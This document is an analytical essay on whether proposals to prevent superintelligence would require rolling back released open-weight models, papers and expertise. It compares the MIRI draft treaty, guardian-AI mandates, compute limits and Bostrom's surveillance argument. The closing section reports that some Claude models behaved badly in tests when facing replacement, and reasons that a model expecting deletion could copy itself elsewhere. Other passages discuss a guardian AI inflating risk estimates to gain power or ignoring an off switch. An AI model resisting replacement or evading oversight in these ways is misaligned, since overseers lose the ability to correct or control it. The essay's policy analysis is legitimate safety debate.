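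Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training, which is limited to 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10²⁴ FLOP each, and the weights of many are public. Scher and colleagues think it is feasible to prevent large modifications to these models, but not to prevent their use. An engineer who keeps gpt-oss-120B at home could therefore go on using it and adapt it to her work, but she couldn't legally train it into something much stronger.

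If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version that accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, has the same numerical limits as the later agreement and MIRI's *Summary* of it. The approval rules became stricter. The earlier version normally let a developer go ahead if the treaty body didn't respond within 30 days, whereas the agreement requires written approval from both countries' inspectors.

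The limit on post-training may have a gap. It applies to each training run, and the definitions don't make clear whether several runs on the same model count together. If they don't, the owner of 16 H100s could split the step from DeepSeek-V3 to R1 into a little over seventy runs of just under 10²² FLOP, none of which would need approval. At one or two weeks each, these runs would still take about one and a half to three years, so the shortage of chips would slow her down more than the legal limit would.

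Scher and colleagues cite two treaties as precedents for a limit below the size of existing models. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to each phase out more than 4,000 warheads. The MIRI agreement would prohibit training another model as large as DeepSeek-R1 but, unlike the treaties, would let everyone keep what they already have.

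An old model can also improve without any training if somebody finds a better way to prompt it. Scher and colleagues want the treaty body to watch for this and adjust its limits. But a lower limit on training wouldn't affect a model that needed no more training. The treaty body would have to restrict the chips used to run the model, and a single H100 can run gpt-oss-120B.

### Old papers under a ban on new research

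The agreement restricts research in four areas: 

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- ways of training a model outside monitored facilities
- the manufacture of AI chips
- the design of better ones

The treaty body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Nobody could fund, supervise, teach or publish the banned research.

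The treaty body would keep a list of approved methods, and training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only those. Libraries and websites would not have to take down old papers, but it would be illegal to use a published method in a larger run if the method was not on the list. This applies denial of use to knowledge instead of chips. The list would also help inspectors catch secret research, because an unfamiliar method in training code would suggest that someone had been inventing new ones.

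The ban on teaching is harder to interpret. Suppose the treaty body bans research on training a model across many small, scattered groups of chips. A lecturer who explains a 2024 paper on the subject might be breaking the ban or might only be teaching the history of the field, and the treaty body would have the power to decide which. If it chose the strict reading, old papers would stay online but the number of people who understood them would slowly fall, which would come close to a rollback of skills.

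For people who already have the skills, the agreement relies on the interviews and employment checks in Article IX. These people can keep working in AI as long as they avoid the banned subjects.

### Why the chips stay

Scher and colleagues admit that a country that still has its chips could break out much faster than the decade or more it might otherwise need. By a rough calculation, a government that seized a data centre with 100,000 H100s and ran them at half speed would pass the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under six hours and match Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute in about 15 days. Preparing the data and code would take longer than that, and nobody knows whether a run of that size would produce anything dangerous.

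Keeping the chips lets people go on using today's AI and also gives countries a reason to join. Members could buy and use chips under supervision, while other countries would normally be refused them. An agreement that destroyed everyone's chips would offer much less. Scher and colleagues describe the choice as a balance between what would work and what governments might accept, and concede that they may not have got the balance exactly right.

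Several other rules are meant to make up for the short breakout time. Within 120 days, countries would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities, where other countries could monitor and, if necessary, disable it. The treaty's governing council could limit how many new chips factories make each year. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a project that was trying to build a superintelligence.

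Under the agreement, a country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over its large clusters or make them permanently unusable. It would also have to help the treaty body certify that it could no longer deploy models above the agreement's limits. Taken literally, those models include gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Removing the large clusters wouldn't be enough, because the country could still run the model on one of its remaining chips. To honestly certify that it couldn't, inspectors would have to find the chips and files that the agreement otherwise lets people keep.

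### A falling ceiling, or no GPUs at all

Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had made a simpler proposal in *Time* magazine in March 2023. He wanted governments to shut down all large clusters of AI chips and cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, lowering the cap over the years as training methods improved.

The compute ceiling might have to fall quickly. If the compute needed for a given capability drops threefold a year, a ceiling that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP has to be close to 10²² after four years to keep that capability out of reach, and 16 H100s can do that much computation in a week or two. After that, governments would have to police machines that the MIRI agreement leaves unmonitored. Yudkowsky's essay didn't include a ban on research, but the later MIRI agreement does, and if the ban worked, the ceiling could fall much more slowly.

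In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he also gave "burn all GPUs" (the graphics chips on which most AI runs) as an example of what a guardian-like AI might do. He used it to illustrate how powerful an AI would have to be to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. He didn't recommend doing it, partly because the AI would need tiny machines to hunt down chips all over the world, which would make the AI needlessly hard to build safely.

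Burning the GPUs would roll back hardware, but people would keep every file, paper and skill. The guardian would have to stop factories from making replacements, and small models would still run slowly on ordinary processors. Even so, overlooking a few chips would matter much less than overlooking a few files, since nobody can copy a chip the way they can copy a file.

### Much higher limits

In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total computation behind anything an AI produces, which is a thousand times MIRI's limit on training. He would also limit an AI's running speed to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed.

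These limits would hardly affect anyone who runs a downloaded model, but Aguirre's ideas for chips could affect them much more. He suggests that chips could require a new licence after each small amount of computation, so a regulator could switch off a model by withholding the next licence. If all powerful chips worked this way, a person with a copy of Kimi K3 could still be unable to run it at full speed.

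Aguirre thinks current chips already have the features needed for a first version of these licences. Scher and colleagues are more doubtful about controlling chips remotely, because owners could refuse to install the necessary updates. They expect good chip security features to take another two to five years to develop. Licences would therefore work better for future chips than for existing ones.

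Aguirre would also make people who create or operate highly capable, general and autonomous AI strictly liable, so they would have to pay for any harm it caused even if they hadn't been careless. Since this covers operators, it could discourage companies from using an old open-weight model as an autonomous agent. It would do little to deter a secret project that hoped to build a superintelligence, because its members would presumably already face risks more serious than a lawsuit.

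He acknowledges that better algorithms may force governments to lower the limits or may make the limits irrelevant. He also warns that once a capability has spread, it is "exceedingly difficult to roll back", and uses this as a reason to stop before anyone develops a dangerous system. He doesn't propose a way to roll back a capability that has already spread.

### Stopping dangerous releases

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang treat the spread of AI to terrorists and hostile states much as governments treat the spread of nuclear weapons. They want governments to track chips and companies to protect their weights from theft. They recommend testing open-weight models before release and say it would be irresponsible to publish any model that could create weapons of mass destruction, partly because people could train it further on dangerous material,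 such as research papers on viruses.

This is a selective freeze, and its test doesn't quite fit a blocking mandate. The rule might allow a model that is useless for making weapons but very good at AI research, even though a guardian would worry about such a model.

Hendrycks and his co-authors instead rely on deterrence to stop a rival superintelligence. They expect the great powers to threaten to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, objects that this works only while countries can see one another's projects and reliably disrupt them. Countries can probably do both today, when frontier training takes many thousands of chips. Sabotage would be much less useful against a small group that built on public models with a few chips, because governments might not know the group existed.

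### Stopping the chip factories

Supporters of a hardware moratorium would halt the production and sale of new AI chips for data centres. They argue that safety measures at the leading companies help only until open models catch up, and that governments can't recall models, data or algorithms already released. Governments can, however, monitor chip factories. A cutting-edge factory costs more than $20 billion, takes years to build and needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

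A moratorium on new AI chips, unlike a freeze on files, could gradually shrink the existing stock. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips are usually used for only a few years. This is partly because owners replace them with better ones, so people would probably keep their old chips longer if no new ones came out.

In the meantime, existing data centres could continue to train models. Some supporters think small-scale cheating wouldn't matter because frontier training needs more than 50,000 chips, but that number will fall if methods keep improving. A moratorium would need a limit on training as well, for at least the first several years. Scher and colleagues treat a ban on new chips as a fallback in case governments can't monitor production or prevent smuggling.

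### Demands to destroy existing models

No prominent plan to prevent superintelligence seems to demand destroying models that are already public. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the practical reason, which is that nobody can carry out a "wholesale rollback" of all the copies once people can download a model.

People have also demanded deletion over copyright. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it asked the court to order the destruction of all GPT models that incorporated its articles. The two companies could find those models on their own computers.

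In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology into the United States, with penalties that reportedly included up to 20 years in prison. The bill aimed to cut American ties with China's AI industry. The import ban might have made downloading DeepSeek's weights a crime, but it wouldn't obviously have required anyone to delete a copy they already had.

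California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. After developers of open models objected, legislators limited this duty to copies under the developer's control, so a shutdown would have left downloaded copies running.

MIRI's research agenda treats the question of what to do about already released models and knowledge as unsolved. Its roughly 400 questions include how far AI could spread before a worldwide halt became impossible, and what could limit the spread of secret training methods after someone had released them. It suggests judging a model before release by whether the world could still halt AI development if everyone had a copy. It also raises the possibility of training existing models not to help with dangerous AI development. This might work for closed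 models, but anyone who had already downloaded a model could keep using the original version.

### What has to be true of today's models

The table shows what each proposal does about models and knowledge already released, and what must be true of today's public models for the proposal to work.

| Proposal | Released models | Papers and experts | What has to be true of public models |
|---|---|---|---|
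| Scher and colleagues | People may run them, but further training has a limit of 10²³ FLOP | Old papers stay online, and inspectors check on experts | They are safe to run, even after some further training |
| Yudkowsky's 2023 ceiling | Copies stay, but large clusters close | No controls | They are safe on small clusters |
| "Burn all GPUs" | Copies stay, but the chips are gone | No controls | They are safe on ordinary processors |
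| Aguirre | People may run them below a very high speed limit | No controls | They are safe on up to about 100,000 H100s |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Copies stay, but developers withhold models that could create weapons of mass destruction | Old papers stay online | They can't help a small group build a rival in secret |
| Hardware moratorium | Copies stay, and people run them on existing chips | No controls | They are safe on the chips that already exist |

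Aguirre's plan and the hardware moratorium rely on the most optimistic assumptions about how dangerous released models are, because they leave the most computing power available to people with downloaded models. Burning the GPUs would work even if those models were much more dangerous, but it would end nearly all of today's use of AI.

MIRI's assumption is more modest than Aguirre's, but it has become harder to defend. In the abstract of their July 2026 conference version, Scher and colleagues still promise to preserve access to "current, safe AI applications", although downloadable models and those that companies use for their own research had improved a great deal since the first version came out in November 2025.

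If a model turned out to be dangerous to run, the treaty body could order the owners of large clusters to switch off any chips whose use it couldn't verify. This would deal with a model that needed hundreds of chips, but the agreement has no comparable measure for a dangerous public model that runs on a single chip.

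## Does a mandate to block rivals justify rollback?

A mandate to block rivals doesn't justify rollback on its own, as long as its holder can keep others from getting enough chips to build a superintelligence. Rollback would be easier to defend if a few chips became enough, and hard to avoid if the mandate allowed no risk at all.

The argument for rollback has three premises:

1. The guardian must prevent every rival superintelligence.
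2. Existing weights, publications and skills make a rival possible.
3. The guardian must remove whatever makes a rival possible.

If all three premises are true, the guardian must remove the existing weights, publications and skills, and so must a treaty body with the same mandate. The first premise only restates the mandate. The second is true in that all of these things would help a builder, although public material is probably not enough without a very large number of chips. The third is much harder to accept.

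### Does everything that helps a rival have to go?

The third premise is more sensible if it requires the guardian only to make sure nobody ever has everything needed to build a rival. Taken literally, it would require the guardian to abolish everything that helps, including electricity, linear algebra and mathematical talent. Rollback doesn't follow from the more sensible version, because a builder needs methods, data, skilled people, electricity and chips at the same time, and a guardian that reliably withholds one of these can leave the rest alone.

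Chips are the obvious thing to withhold because nobody can copy them. Suppose again that a dangerous system takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train. With today's methods, someone with every paper, every open model and the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored would need about 4,000 years to train it.

A guardian far ahead of everyone else could also wait until somebody starts building a rival and stop them then. When critics asked how a nanny would recognise a technology smarter than itself, Goertzel compared it to a highly intelligent person supervising the creative projects of a room full of chimps. The comparison works only if the guardian can monitor everyone who might build a rival, but a training run lasting months would give it plenty of time to look.

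### What if chips stop being enough?

A defender of rollback can reply that rivals may come to need much less of the compute being withheld. If the amount needed falls threefold a year, the 4,000 years shrink to one year in less than eight years. A freeze on research would slow this decline, but someone could still make a large discovery in secret, and the old papers and weights would become much more dangerous when it was too late to collect them.

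This is a reason to act early, but not a very good reason to rely on rollback. If a few chips are enough, a single surviving copy of the right files may be enough too. An enforcer is unlikely to find every copy, so rollback would be least reliable in the situation where the world most needed it.

The guardian may also fail to detect a secret project. Rollback would slow such a project by leaving it fewer papers and experts, which would give the guardian more time to find it. But a guardian that can't find a data centre will probably be even worse at finding a hidden drive that contains weights or papers.

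The most interesting reply is that the guardian may stop working. It could break down, its makers could switch it off, or its mandate could end. If the chance of this were 1% a year, it would be about 39% over 50 years. Without rollback, the old weights and papers would still be there afterwards. Rolling them back would give the world more time before anyone could build a rival.

How much more time a rollback would provide depends on what else the guardian leaves behind. If people keep their chips and general scientific education, they might relearn the field in only a few years. The guardian's own weights would also be far more dangerous than anything on Hugging Face, so a rollback that spared them would leave the greatest danger in place. Limiting the number of chips while the guardian works and keeping a treaty body ready to take over would probably be more useful than a rollback.

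Rollback makes more sense for a closed model that is already dangerous to run, because its developer can find the copies and everyone else would lose fairly little.

### How much risk should the mandate allow?

Scher and colleagues write that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". They contrast this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is worth having because it probably kept the number of nuclear powers low, even though it didn't stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from getting the bomb. They think one superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

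This is an understandable goal for a treaty, but it would be a risky instruction to give a guardian AI that took it literally. Suppose that 10,000 people hold copies of a dangerous model, and that each has a one in a billion chance of building a rival in any given year because they can't get the chips. Over 50 years, the chance that one of them succeeds is roughly

10,000 × 50 × 10⁻⁹ = 0.0005

or one in 2,000. If the mandate allows a risk of one in 1,000 over that period, the guardian can leave all 10,000 alone. If it allows no risk, the guardian has to keep searching. Even after it has erased 9,999 copies, the last holder still has a one in 20 million chance, which is not zero. The same is true of the last expert, and of a teenager who might become one.

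The numbers are invented, but they also show that the guardian can reduce the risk either by reducing the number of people who hold the model or by lowering each holder's chance of success. If withholding chips makes success a thousand times less likely, it reduces the risk as much as erasing 999 of every 1,000 copies would, without requiring house searches.

In practice, Scher and colleagues accept some risk, because their agreement leaves small clusters and home computers unmonitored, but they don't put a number on it. A human institution can perhaps manage without a number, because its budget is limited, its inspectors get tired and courts sometimes order it to stop. A superintelligence might have none of these limits, so its instructions would need to include an acceptable level of risk.

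Nuclear regulators already work with such limits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one case of serious core damage per reactor every 10,000 years of operation. An acceptable limit for a rival superintelligence would surely be much lower, since it might kill everyone. The limit would also be much harder to check, because engineers can test pumps and valves, but nobody has a good way to estimate how likely a stranger with a downloaded model is to build a superintelligence. A guardian that wanted more power could raise its estimate. It would therefore make sense to turn the limit into concrete rules that outsiders could check, such as a maximum number of unmonitored chips.

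The limit should also account for the dangers of enforcement. If hunting down the last copy had a one in 1,000 chance of starting a war or creating a permanent dictatorship, taking that risk to remove a one in 20 million chance of a rival would be absurd. But an instruction that allowed no risk of a rival and didn't cover wars or dictatorships would require it.

### Forbidden means, expiry dates and outside review

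A mandate could forbid the worst measures, such as searching a private home without a court order, altering people's memories or killing anyone. Such a list would protect people even if the guardian's risk estimates were wrong. But a superintelligence may think of something that nobody thought to forbid, such as making AI research so boring that nobody wants to do it. A short list of permitted means, such as tracking large clusters and switching them off, would be safer, but it would leave the guardian less able to deal with surprises.

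Goertzel's rule against acts that a large majority would oppose might protect the files on home computers, but it would do very little to protect AI experts. There are only a few thousand leading researchers, and a frightened majority might approve of locking them up.

An expiry date on the mandate also counts against rollback. Goertzel thinks a permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable, so he limits his AI nanny to 200 years. A limit on chips can end when the mandate does, but nobody can bring back a destroyed archive or a dead researcher. The holder of a temporary mandate therefore has a reason to prefer measures that people can later undo.

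The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues has no expiry date, but it is supposed to end when people can build superintelligence safely. One suggested condition for ending it is a strong field of alignment research (research on making AI systems do what people intend) with years of success. Alignment researchers would need old papers, models to experiment on and colleagues who understand them. A thorough rollback could take these away and so prolong the ban.

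The agreement also limits the use of force. Attacks on an AI project must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and countries can't use them as a pretext to take territory or overthrow a government. The attacker must state publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop. The Executive Council then reviews the attack, but the council initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus. If either carried out the attack, it could apparently block a finding against itself. All members can attend a review conference every three years, but only the council can adopt amendments. An independent court would be better than the council at reviewing attacks.

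Reviewing a guardian AI would be harder still. Goertzel wants his AI nanny to stay open when thoughtful people suggest that it has misunderstood its goals, but he admits that it might misunderstand this instruction too. The reviewers would also need an off switch, or the guardian could ignore them. A guardian that expects people to use the switch has an extra reason to destroy the old weights first, so the mandate would have to forbid this explicitly.

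### Joy's call to give up dangerous knowledge

People argued about much of this long before today's AI models existed. In *Why the future doesn’t need us*, published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. He feared that these technologies could copy themselves and that knowledge alone would be enough to cause mass destruction. Joy (2000) says his unease began in 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a conference.

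He proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". According to an account posted by IATP, an American policy institute, he cited the US government's decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. He also thought verification would require scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics.

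Joy asked people to stop looking for new knowledge, not to destroy what they already had, so he proposed a freeze in the terms used here. His precedent is also mixed. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, but the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 and then secretly ran an enormous programme for two decades. Codes of ethics did not stop thousands of scientists from working on it.

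Goertzel similarly objected that if the United States stopped developing AI, China and Russia would see an opportunity and carry on. This is a serious problem if one country holds back voluntarily, but a much less serious one if the United States and China both want to enforce an agreement.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, answered that the new technologies were inevitable and should be managed with ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. In the Kurzweil Library's *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, he added that nobody could stop them "without adopting a totalitarian system", and that giving up broad areas of knowledge would prevent people from developing defences. His example was computer viruses, which he thought people had largely controlled because many responsible experts understood them.

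Kurzweil's warning about totalitarianism seems right for a rollback of AI knowledge, which would have to extend to private homes and perhaps to what people know. It is less convincing against a limit on large clusters of chips, since governments already inspect nuclear plants and slaughterhouses without being totalitarian. Kurzweil was talking about stopping whole fields of technology, and a ban on the largest training runs is much narrower.

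He supported narrow bans himself, which he called "fine-grained relinquishment", and thought the hardest question was how narrow to make them. Goertzel doubted that governments were quick or sophisticated enough to enforce even these, which is partly why he wanted an AI nanny. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, another critique of Joy, published on the site Writings by Ray Kurzweil, called relinquishment a utopian fantasy that coercive enforcement would turn into a "frightening dystopia".

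The argument about defences depends on who does the defending. A treaty body would need many people who understand AI well enough to recognise a dangerous project, and a rollback of skills would eventually leave it without such people. A guardian AI might do the work alone, but then nobody could check its work.

Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, objected to Joy for another reason. In MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), he found it arrogant to think that human logic can anticipate the effects of our acts. He had a point about choosing which knowledge to give up, since few readers of the transformer paper in 2017 could have known that it would lead to ChatGPT. An enforcer picking papers to withdraw today would make similar mistakes. But if we can't foresee a technology's effects, we also can't be confident that it is safe, so his argument doesn't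 show that research should continue.

Few specialists have come to support the idea since then. Sotala and Yampolskiy reviewed proposals for dealing with dangerous AI and listed regulation, but not relinquishment, among the most promising.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom (2019) gave a more careful argument for extreme prevention in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white or grey, representing inventions that are useful or do tolerable harm, but there may be a black ball, an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, civilisation will at some point almost certainly face devastation unless it becomes much better at policing individuals and coordinating states.

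In Bostrom's "easy nukes" example, anybody can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments can't ration the ingredients, because they are everywhere. Censorship is at best a stopgap, since people might rediscover the method. Threats of punishment don't deter everyone, and Bostrom calls the people who would go ahead regardless the "apocalyptic residual".

Reducing the number of such people somewhat would also do little good. He estimates that halving it might lower the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether destroying civilisation would take one person or thousands. If the number required could lie anywhere within four powers of ten, with each power equally likely, halving the number of dangerous people covers only log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3 of one power, or about 7.5% of the range. Removing half of the world's AI experts might achieve just as little, if a small team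 is enough to build a rival.

Bostrom's remedy is preventive policing, which he illustrates with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around their neck with cameras and microphones. AI programs monitor the recordings and alert an officer to anything suspicious, and the officer can send the police. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output. He also thinks that after the destruction of a few cities, people might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

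The panopticon is an extreme form of denial of use. People keep their books and skills, and the police step in when someone starts to use them for something terrible. Bostrom says some technological regress would be ideal for uranium enrichment, but he doubts it is possible and prefers to slow dangerous advances and speed up protective ones. So even an argument that extends to cameras around everyone's neck doesn't support rollback. A rollback would probably need just as much surveillance, because the enforcer would have to find files that nobody is using.

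He doesn't say whether the world should, on balance, build this system, and he lists serious dangers, such as despots who become impossible to overthrow and a world government that adopts a bad ideology and never lets anyone try an alternative. One option he considers is building the surveillance in advance but keeping it mostly switched off, though he concedes that even this could make oppression more likely.

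Today's AI is also very different from easy nukes, because the dangerous part still takes thousands of chips. For now, Bostrom's argument supports watching large clusters. It would support watching everyone only if a person at home could build a superintelligence, and a freeze on research is meant to keep that from becoming possible.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* questions how vulnerable the world is, arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that we needn't assume technology will keep advancing. The first objection is much weaker for AI than for bombs. Someone building a rival superintelligence may mean well and expect it to cure cancer, so the danger doesn't depend on how many people want to destroy the world. The second objection is more helpful because it raises the option of stopping the advance instead of policing everyone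 afterwards.

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns about the downsides of relying too much on governance. If he is right, a mandate that keeps expanding to prevent unlikely disasters could itself become a disaster.

### Would blocking rivals lead to authoritarian rule?

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse parts of their plan, including central control of AI infrastructure and tracking of researchers, but they argue that the present course is more dangerous. If a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology in history, and they might never have to give it up. A halt would give the world time to create better institutions. They suggest that, in the meantime, the new powers be kept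 narrow, open to public view and under the control of several countries.

This is a reasonable argument for having a treaty rather than none, but it doesn't show that a harsher treaty is better than a milder one. A rollback would also make it difficult to keep officials' powers narrow, since an official looking for a file has to be able to search almost anywhere.

The reply doesn't work for a guardian AI, because the guardian is itself a superintelligence. Whoever controls it has the power that Scher and colleagues worry about, and if nobody controls it, the world depends on how well its makers chose its goals. Goertzel accepts that one party might install his AI nanny without asking everyone else's permission, although he would also consider cooperation between governments.

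Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, makes a related objection to controlling models at all. He argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, any more than they can for a computer or a pen. He concludes that safety rules will leave the public with a restricted service while a few insiders keep the full model. A rollback that erased public copies but not the companies' own would create this inequality immediately.

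Howard also argues that limits on computing power can't work without surveillance of personal computers, because volunteers could connect their gaming machines and train a model together. He thinks governments should regulate the use of AI instead of its development. His warning about volunteers is fair, but home internet connections are slow for training large models, and the MIRI draft would restrict research on making such scattered training work. Regulating use seems sensible for a medical chatbot, but it would come too late for a superintelligence that could escape its developer's control before anyone deployed it.

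### Thought, speech, movement and science

The United Nations' International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows governments to restrict speech and leaving a country if the restrictions are provided for by law and necessary for purposes such as national security. It protects the freedom to seek and receive information as well as to publish it, so withdrawing an old paper affects its readers' rights too. The covenant allows no such restrictions on freedom of thought, which governments can't suspend even in an emergency. Erasing a researcher's memory would therefore violate the covenant, however useful it might be.

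The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights protects science more directly. Its members must respect the freedom that scientific research requires, and everyone has a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. The UN committee that oversees the covenant said in 2020 that this right includes taking part in science. Governments may limit the right by law, but only to promote the general welfare. The United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but not this one, and China has done the reverse, so the two countries that would lead the MIRI agreement have not accepted the same obligations.

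A ban on research towards superintelligence would restrict all of these freedoms except freedom of thought. If it really prevented human extinction, it would be easy to argue that it was necessary. This is harder to argue for rollback, which is hardly necessary if a limit on chips would achieve the same goal with much less interference. The initial argument for rollback had the same weakness.

Stopping people from doing something is also morally different from punishing them for what they know. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might treat a researcher's deliberate attempt to build a superintelligence as a crime against humanity. This is severe, but researchers can avoid punishment by not making the attempt, whereas experts can't unlearn their skills, which most of them acquired when it was legal to do so.

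### What users and safety researchers would lose

A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to a company, and a small business can adapt one to a language that the big developers neglect. If an enforcer erased these models, their users would have to depend on whichever services the authorities still allowed. A tight limit on chips could remove much of this benefit too, but a limit on large clusters would leave small models running.

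Safety researchers would lose even more. Howard points out that people with the full model can train it further and study or change its internal workings, which chatbot users can't. Cooper and colleagues, for example, needed Llama's weights to study which books it had memorised. Without open weights, outside researchers would need a company's permission for similar work, and nobody could check earlier findings about a model that no longer existed.

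Some of this loss may be worth accepting for a truly dangerous model. Safety researchers could still study it in a secure facility if the enforcer had kept a copy.

### Do the models have interests of their own?

If AI models can be harmed, destroying their weights might wrong them. Nobody knows whether they can be harmed, but the possibility was one reason Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its released models. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and to record any preferences they express about future models.

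Anthropic also cited some users' attachment to particular models and what researchers can learn from old ones. In tests, some Claude models had also behaved badly when they faced replacement and had no acceptable way to object. A policy of destroying models could make this worse, because a capable model that expected deletion would have a reason to copy itself somewhere safe.

The models' possible interests are not a strong argument against removing most copies of their weights. The copies are identical, and a file presumably feels nothing while no computer is running it. It may matter to the model whether anyone can ever run it again, but keeping one copy is enough to make that possible, and storing it is cheap.

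A treaty body could therefore keep one encrypted copy of each model and divide the key among several countries, so that no single country could decrypt a copy. This would preserve the models for their own sake and for later research. But the archive would be an obvious target for thieves, and a guardian whose mandate allowed no risk would have to destroy it.
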